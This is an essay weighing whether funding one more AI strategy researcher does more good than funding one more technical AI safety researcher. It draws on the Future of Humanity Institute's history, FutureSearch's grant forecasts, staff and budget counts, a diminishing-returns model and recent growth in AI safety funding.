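Sandberg's history contains some evidence about less successful work. The institute's first major project, with European Union funding, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Its researchers produced many widely cited papers, but by about 2010 the academic debate had settled into fixed positions, and they had concluded that the field's likely impact was minor compared with AI and global catastrophes. Another project, paid for by the reinsurance company Amlin, produced a scoring system for systemic risk in insurance. Sandberg calls it useful but "not a natural fit", and the institute later handed the work to others. Amlin supplied about a fifth of the institute's funding between 2005 and 2016.

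From November 2005 to July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and 5 books. None of these 88 works is among those 80,000 Hours now recommends as influential older macrostrategy research. A short reading list is a harsh test, and the institute had to do some less relevant work to pursue academic grants. Some of the early papers also helped Bostrom and his colleagues reach their later ideas. Still, the few famous examples are a small part of the work that was done.

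The institute gave researchers contracts of two or three years because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, and Sandberg estimates that it offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them. Being turned down didn't always mean that a person's research was poor, since the institute also wanted people who fitted its unusual culture. But even a famous institute with many applicants to choose from apparently decided that most of its hires were not worth keeping on.

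A list of successes leaves out all of this. A list of five successes would look the same whether there were 10 attempts (a 50% success rate) or 500 (1%). To estimate the rate of uptake, someone would have to choose a set of research projects before knowing how they turned out and then follow all of them.

### Forecasts for 18 proposals

A company called FutureSearch has started something like this with *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, which covers 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking money at the end of July 2026. For each proposal, an AI forecaster estimated the chance of success if a donor gave nothing, part of the missing money, or all of it. The forecasts allow for other donors stepping in, so the difference between the forecasts is meant to show the effect of the donation itself.

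A project counted as successful if, by the end of 2028, a named outsider took a publicly documented action that required substantial resources and relied on the project's new work. Passing citations and social media attention didn't count. FutureSearch then wrote a specific test for each proposal. Three came from organizations that do macrostrategy: Forethought, the AI Futures Project, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent suffering on a vast scale. Six others were mainly for technical research.

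| Proposal | Test of success | Request | Chance with no donation | Chance if fully funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategy** | | | | |
| Forethought | Two official policy documents cite its research as a basis for action | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% |
| AI Futures Project | Officials use its materials in two government settings | $456,000 | 43% | 52% |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Two outside publications build on its research | $400,000 | 38% | 55% |
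| **Technical** | | | | |
| Apart Research | Two outside safety groups build on or cite its research | $820,000 | 37% | 59% |
| GPAI Policy Lab | One outside body uses, pilots or cites its proof-of-training work | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% |
| Standalone world-models | A safety group adopts its results | $200,000 | 21% | 34% |
| Understanding Trust | Two safety groups adopt its research | $144,000 | 22% | 33% |
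| Transluce | Two AI companies or safety institutes report using its tools | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% |
| Timaeus | Two outside groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% |

On average, full funding raises the chance of success from 31% to 43% for the strategy proposals and from 26% to 39% for the technical ones. The increases are almost the same, at 12 and 13 percentage points. Few other estimates use a similar procedure for both kinds of work.

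The tests vary a lot in difficulty, though. The Center on Long-Term Risk needs two authors to build on its work, which is much easier than Forethought's task of persuading officials to cite its research as a basis for action in two policy documents. Forethought would also get no credit under its test if every major AI company adopted its safeguards against coups. The two organizations' forecasts might be reversed if they swapped tests. FutureSearch also left out proposals that didn't suit this kind of test, such as shared community resources.

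FutureSearch sells forecasts, and the exercise advertises its product. The company says its forecaster has outperformed leading off-the-shelf AI agents on thousands of other questions, but nobody can score these 18 forecasts until the end of 2028. The forecaster worked from public information and did not contact the applicants.

FutureSearch published a comparison of its forecasts for three of the proposals with forecasts by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The two roughly agreed on Transluce. For ControlAI, an advocacy group that gathers politicians' signatures, Claude gave a 55% chance of success without a donation and FutureSearch gave 39%, partly because Claude accepted the group's own count of its supporters. For the GPAI Policy Lab, Claude gave 28% and FutureSearch gave 11%. Claude had found evidence that FutureSearch missed, including that the lab's chief executive sits on a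 scientific panel advising on the EU's AI law. These gaps of 16 and 17 points are larger than the 14 points that full funding adds to the average proposal's chance of success, so the forecasts are not precise enough to rank proposals whose results are close.

### A rate of uptake

The forecasts can at least provide a rough rate for additional staff. At Forethought's cost of about $324,000 for a year of staff time, the three strategy requests would pay for the following:

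| Proposal | Staff-years | Increase in chance of success | Increase per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 9.0 | 9 points | 1 point |
| AI Futures Project | 1.4 | 9 points | 6 points |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 1.2 | 17 points | 14 points |

In the earlier example of an AI safety funder, one more researcher had a 10% chance of moving the money, and was a better use of funds than the grants only if that chance was at least 6.5%. The range of 1% to 14% includes both figures, so the forecasts don't show whether the researcher is worth hiring. The forecasts also cover easier events than the one in the example, since getting two outsiders to build on a paper usually takes less than getting a funder to move $10 million. But each test counts only one route to influence, and a researcher may have several.

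The historical cases extend the range in both directions. Uptake can come close to 100% when a funder has asked for the research and trusts the people doing it, as Good Ventures did with Open Philanthropy. It is probably well under 1% for a typical paper from the Future of Humanity Institute's early years, counting only traceable decisions by governments or companies. Uptake of a new macrostrategist's work could be anywhere between these, depending mostly on who is waiting for the results.

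Knowing exactly how often research is used would not settle the value of the next researcher, because the decisions it influences vary so much in value. If the Global Priorities Project deserves 5% of the credit and the research funded was twice as good as the spending it replaced, its advice was worth £62.5 million of British research spending. If the government would have done the same anyway, the advice was worth nothing. Ehrlich's warning may have had a large negative value. Most of the people behind the well-known successes were also early to their subjects, while the next researcher will join others who are already looking for what those people missed.

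## Staff numbers, budgets and diminishing returns

If returns fall as a field grows, the value of the next researcher depends partly on how many people already work in it. Staff and money are easier to count than most other quantities in these estimates, but the counts still vary a lot because people disagree about whom to include.

### How many people do this work

Rethink Priorities' *Doing Prioritization Better* estimated the number of full-time equivalent (FTE) staff doing prioritization at ten organizations connected with effective altruism. One FTE is the work of one person employed full time.

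| What the staff compare | FTE | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Projects within one cause | 198.1 | 89% |
| Causes | 19.5 | 9% |
| Projects across causes | 3.95 | 2% |

The first row includes many people who would not usually be called prioritization researchers. About 45 are grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, and 32 FTE are at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies threats that AI may pose to security. Without these two groups, the row's total falls to about 121.

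The ten organizations do not include Forethought, the AI Futures Project or the Center on Long-Term Risk. The team also put all five FTE at 80,000 Hours in the first row, because that organization had decided to concentrate on AI. By the same rule, comparing the risk of an AI-enabled coup with the risk of misaligned AI counts as work within one cause. The 19.5 figure is therefore a rough count of global priorities researchers and leaves out most AI macrostrategists.

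The figure of 19.5 is also out of date. The Global Priorities Institute accounted for 15.8 of it and has since closed, so fewer than four remain unless its researchers found similar work elsewhere. The team suspects that effective altruism badly neglects comparisons across causes, but the team's own members do about three-quarters of that work, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

80,000 Hours guesses that there are "probably only dozens" of dedicated AI macrostrategy researchers. It lists about a dozen places where someone might do this work, but warns that many of these jobs also involve other duties.

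Technical safety is a much larger field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 67 active organizations with 604 FTE staff, and estimates that the staff count grows by 21% a year, doubling about every 3.6 years. A separate list covers about 500 people in AI policy, governance, advocacy and strategy, including eight at Forethought and five each at the AI Futures Project and the Center on Long-Term Risk.

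The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made an intuitive guess for each organization. The technical list includes 48 FTE at MATS and two other organizations that mainly train or support researchers, which makes the total too high. But it counts only 85 at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined, which is probably too low. One commenter noticed that the author's figures for past years rise with each revision, and suggested that the true current total might be 50–100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 people. The author replied that a change of method explains part of the revision, since the new figures assume that each organization has always been its present size.

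A journalist's count of safety staff at AI companies also suggests that 604 is too low. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. Using her number for the companies would raise the technical total to about 890. However, Mentat points out that the count has no clear definition of safety work, so it may include people whose jobs have little to do with catastrophic risk.

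### The next strategist and the next technical researcher

Under logarithmic returns, one more person adds an amount of good inversely proportional to the number already there. The next strategist is worth more than the next technical researcher if

value of doubling strategy ÷ value of doubling technical work > number of strategists ÷ number of technical researchers.

The threshold on the right depends on which counts one believes. "Dozens" could reasonably mean 50.

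| Strategists | Technical researchers | Doubling strategy must be worth at least |
|---|---|---|
| 18 (the three organizations above) | 604 | 1/34 of doubling technical work |
| 50 | 604 | 1/12 |
| 50 | 890 | 1/18 |
| 50 | 1,200 | 1/24 |
| 100 | 604 | 1/6 |

If doubling either field did the same amount of good, adding one strategist to a field of 50 would be worth about 12 times as much as adding one technical researcher to a field of 604. People who argue that strategy is valuable because so few people work on it can easily assume, without saying so, that the two doublings are equally good.

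Growing from one person to 50 takes 5.6 doublings, and growing from one to 604 takes 9.2. The assumption that all doublings are equally valuable therefore implies that the 50 strategists have together done 61% as much good as the 604 technical researchers, which is hard to believe without strong evidence.

The break-even case is much easier to accept. If doubling strategy is worth exactly one-twelfth as much, the strategists have together done about 5% as much good as the technical researchers. Anyone who thinks the strategists have done more than that should prefer adding a strategist to adding a technical researcher. That could be true even if the average strategist has been somewhat less productive than the average technical researcher, because returns have fallen less in the smaller field. This test assumes that the same returns curve has held since the first person joined each field,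 which is probably least accurate for the founders.

The model behind logarithmic returns depends on all the work ever done in a field, so comparing current headcounts may also be wrong. Strategy has a long history for its size. If an average of 25 people have worked on it for 20 years, they have put in 500 person-years, while a technical field of 604 people that has always grown by 21% a year has put in about 3,200. Using these totals raises the threshold from one-twelfth to nearly one-sixth. But much of the strategy work done before large language models may no longer be useful, and discounting it would lower the threshold.

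### Why returns to strategy might fall faster or slower

Strategic findings are easy to copy, so once someone has shown convincingly that a risk deserves attention, a second paper making the same case is useful mainly as a check. Technical researchers, by contrast, may have to repeat their work for each new model, so a field of 600 people can stay busy without much duplication.

Strategists also have few readers who can act on their work. Suppose 40 grantmakers can each investigate two new strategic ideas a year, and 50 strategists each produce two. The strategists then produce 100 ideas a year, but the grantmakers only have time for 80. A 51st strategist helps only if their ideas are better than the ones they displace, so the value of adding strategists falls much faster than logarithmic returns imply. Decisions can also be infrequent. If a funder sets its priorities once a year, a finding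 that arrives a month late has to wait eleven months to influence them.

But the number of questions to research may be growing. Forethought's planned topics for 2026 included the character that companies should give their AI systems, deals between people and AIs, and the governance of space, as well as its existing work on coups and on what a good future would look like. Its smaller budget for the year covered 12.93 full-time-equivalent staff, so even if they all did research, the five topics would average fewer than three people each. Events also reopen old questions, because a plan for a world with one leading AI company is not much use when there are several.

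The growth of technical safety also changes the comparison. Suppose one strategist makes the whole technical field 1% more productive by steering people to better projects. That is equivalent to adding six researchers to a field of 600, or 12 to a field of 1,200. If each extra researcher adds half as much in the larger field, the strategist does the same amount of good in both, but in the larger field is twice as valuable relative to an extra technical researcher.

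In a field of 600 researchers, a strategist needs to raise overall productivity by only about 0.17% to contribute as much as one extra researcher. Moving two average researchers to projects that are 50% more valuable would achieve this, provided the strategist can identify those projects.

### What leaders would spend

In surveys in 2019 and 2024, leaders of organizations connected with effective altruism said how they thought the movement should divide its resources. According to Rethink Priorities, the average share for cause prioritization fell from 9.4% to 5.5%, while the share for AI safety stayed about the same.

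The 2019 question's "resources" included the skills and influence of the movement's roughly 1,000 most engaged people, but the 2024 question was only about money. Someone could therefore consistently think that prioritization should get 9% of the best people and 5% of the money.

The respondents were different too. The 33 people in the 2019 survey included four from the Future of Humanity Institute and two from the Global Priorities Institute, who probably valued this work highly. Their answers are unlikely to explain the whole fall, though. If the other 27 had already favoured 5.5% in 2019, the six would have had to favour an average of 27%.

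Even the lower share is large compared with what the movement spends. The 2024 respondents wanted 26.8% of the money to go to AI safety, about five times the share for cause prioritization. Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $400 million to AI safety in 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. At the respondents' ratio, cause prioritization would get over $80 million, enough for about 250 people at Forethought's costs. The field had about 20 people before the Global Priorities Institute closed, or perhaps 70 including macrostrategists.

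This is weak evidence that leaders want 250 researchers. They gave most of the smaller causes on the list 3–5% each, perhaps only because they were reluctant to give any listed cause nothing, and only 25 people responded.

Another question in the 2019 survey bears on how far returns have fallen. Leaders estimated the chance that some cause deserved over 20% of the movement's resources but was receiving little attention. The average answer was 43% and the median 37%, which suggests they thought there was plenty left to find. But one respondent put the chance at only 5%, and the chance of finding such a cause within five years at 2%. The value of hiring someone to look depends on the chance of finding such a cause and on how much one more person would raise it.

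### Why low spending proves little

Prioritization research may be small because funders examined it and found it poor value. Recent events give only weak support for that explanation.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024 after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the contracts of the institute's remaining staff, according to a statement quoted by 404 Media. The institute blamed "administrative headwinds", and Anders Sandberg described a "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy", the Oxford Times reports. This is the institute's side, and a dispute between a research group and its university is weak evidence about the value of the research.

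The Global Priorities Institute ran from 2018 to 2025, according to its *History of GPI*. The reasons it closed are less clear, but it had substantial funding. Open Philanthropy recommended about $2.5 million for the institute's running costs, and its later grants added about $3.1 million.

Good Ventures' advisers at Coefficient Giving recommend Forethought to other donors, but Good Ventures itself gives Forethought nothing. A donor who knows only that Good Ventures doesn't fund Forethought might wrongly conclude that the advisers had rejected its work. Forethought therefore relies mostly on private donors who share its outlook, few of whom can easily give millions.

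Low spending on a field would be good evidence that it deserves little money only if low spending were much more common in such fields than in fields that deserve more. Suppose 90% of abstract research fields that deserve little money stay small, and 70% of those that deserve more also stay small because they are hard to evaluate and have few natural customers. Someone who thought a field had a 50% chance of deserving more money should lower that estimate only to 44% on learning that the field is small.

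The reverse inference, that extra work in a small field must have high returns, is just as weak. Some fields are small because nobody has worked out how to make progress in them, or because few people can do the work well.

### What an extra person costs

Forethought published two possible budgets for 2026: $4.1 million for 12.93 full-time-equivalent staff (FTE) and $5.1 million for 16.02. The larger budget adds 3.09 FTE for $1 million, or about $324,000 per added FTE. The average cost per FTE is about $317,000 in the smaller budget and $318,000 in the larger, so expansion does not seem to make each person much more expensive. Because the budgets are rounded to the nearest $100,000, the cost per added FTE could be between about $291,000 and $356,000.

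This is far more than a salary because it includes overheads and a share of programme costs such as fellowships and events. Some of that spending helps to get the research used, so an estimate that leaves it out should also assume the researcher is less likely to influence anyone. The cost per researcher may be even higher, because some of the FTE may be operations staff.

Donors also need to consider costs, because they are comparing the good done per dollar rather than per person. If a technical researcher costs half as much as a strategist, doubling strategy work has to be worth at least one-sixth as much as doubling technical work, instead of one-twelfth, for an extra dollar to do at least as much good in strategy.

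### More money than people

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. In 2025, a single funder gave over 44 times as much. In 2026, 80,000 Hours reports that Coefficient Giving plans to spend more than $1 billion. At 21% a year, the number of technical staff would have grown less than fivefold between 2017 and 2025. The number probably grew faster than that, since the count overstates the size of the early field, but funding has almost certainly grown faster than staff.

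Growth in AI safety funding makes each researcher worth more in dollars. If returns to that funding are logarithmic, the last dollar of a $1 billion budget does 40% as much good as the last dollar of a $400 million budget, so a funder should be willing to pay 2.5 times as much for the same researcher. This applies equally to strategists and technical researchers, so it affects whether to hire but not which of the two to choose.

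Larger budgets also make it easier for a strategist to justify their salary. In the earlier example of an AI safety funder, the researcher had a 10% chance of moving $10 million a year to grants that were twice as good. That sum is now at most 1% of what Coefficient Giving plans to spend, so a researcher could influence a much smaller share of a funder's spending and still be a good investment.

The shortage has shifted to grantmakers. A managing director at Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker would probably move over $30 million in the first year, and that without one the money would usually sit in an account for another year. If that delay reduces the value of $30 million in grants by more than 1.7%, the grantmaker is a better hire than the strategist in the example, whose work was worth $500,000. AI is advancing so fast that the loss could easily exceed 1.7%.

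Coefficient Giving was recruiting grantmakers when its staff made this argument, and it is also 80,000 Hours' main funder, so donors may want to discount the argument somewhat. The extra grants may also be worse than average. But a strategist whose findings take up grantmakers' time will achieve less while grantmakers are this busy. Findings that save them time, for example by ruling out a group of proposals, should be worth relatively more.

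### The Anthropic money

Much more money may become available. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values Anthropic's main charitable commitments at about $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November. These commitments are a company fund, shares pledged by employees, and the company's matching gifts. A thousandth of that total would pay for 50 strategists for almost nine years. The seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their own shares, worth another $112 billion at the offer price, but this promise is not legally binding.

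Little of this money can be spent yet. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring. The founders may have to wait until November 2027, and Anthropic has not said when its fund will start giving. The commitments are in shares, and Canelakes notes that the total fell by $12 billion in a few days, while FTX's collapse showed how quickly such wealth can disappear.

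A dollar given to a small organization before spring may therefore be worth more than one given afterwards. In late 2025, Forethought had enough money to run on its smaller budget until mid-December 2026, and was asking for another $3.9 million to expand and to keep going until June 2027. Alexandra Bates gave it $50,000 on Manifund, enough to pay for about eight weeks of one person's work, and called it "at least somewhat funding constrained".

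Donors who have not decided what to support are the natural audience for global priorities research, but the Global Priorities Institute closed the year before these donors appeared. Suppose a researcher could improve 1% of the $144 billion by 10%. By the break-even rule for funders, this would be worth about $131 million, so a $324,000 researcher would need a 0.25% chance of success. The research would have to be ready in time, but some of the money will probably be given slowly, because many employees will use donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing money on to charities.

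The new money could also widen the gap between technical safety and strategy, because employees of AI companies may prefer to fund technical work they understand over research that questions what their employer is doing. If so, an additional strategist would become more valuable relative to an additional technical safety researcher. Forethought accepts donations from employees of AI companies but tracks how much of its funding comes from them.

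### Whether AI will do the research instead

AI systems may soon be able to do some strategy research at very little cost. Forecasting is an obvious candidate, since they can practise on thousands of questions whose answers are already known.

An AI system that forecast as well as the best human forecasters would weaken the case for hiring someone whose main skill is putting probabilities on well-defined events. It might strengthen the case for hiring other strategists, who could use it to check dozens of assumptions in an afternoon. Forecasters usually answer questions that someone else has written and often learn the results within months, while macrostrategists have to decide which questions matter, and many of their answers will not be testable for years.

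Judging research may be harder to hand over to AI. Suppose experts compare many pairs of AI safety proposals and pick the better one in each. An AI system agrees with their choices 60% of the time, and other experts agree 75% of the time. If the pairs are typical of proposals, those rates correspond to correlations of about 0.3 and 0.7 with the experts' ratings. If the best project is also a hundred times as good as the median, and the experts' ratings are right, a funder that relied on the system instead of a human expert would choose a project about 3.5 times as good as the average, rather than one about 11 times as good.

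Such a test would need many pairs, because a score of 60% on 100 pairs is barely distinguishable from guessing. It would also measure agreement with experts, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks for correctly disagreeing with them.

Whether to hire now depends more on how soon AI will match human researchers than on whether it already has. In the AI safety funder example, hiring the researcher broke even if the finding changed the grants about eight months earlier than they would otherwise have changed. If an AI system could produce the same finding six months after the researcher, the hire would not be worth the cost. This risk is greatest for junior strategists, who may spend their first year learning. If an intelligence explosion happened in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecast, they would have very little time to contribute.

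80,000 Hours thinks it unwise to count on AI automating macrostrategy soon, because AI progress is so uneven across tasks. This unevenness could favour strategists over technical researchers. AI systems learn most easily on tasks where someone can check the result, and technical safety has more of these than macrostrategy. If AI systems did as much technical safety work as the existing 600 people, logarithmic returns would halve the value of the next human technical researcher. A good strategist would then be choosing projects for people and for teams of AI systems, which can switch projects in a day.

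Whether to hire now also depends on how soon people need the research. Work on how to govern space could probably wait a few years for better AI tools. Advice on what to do with the first Anthropic donations is needed by the spring, when employees may start giving.
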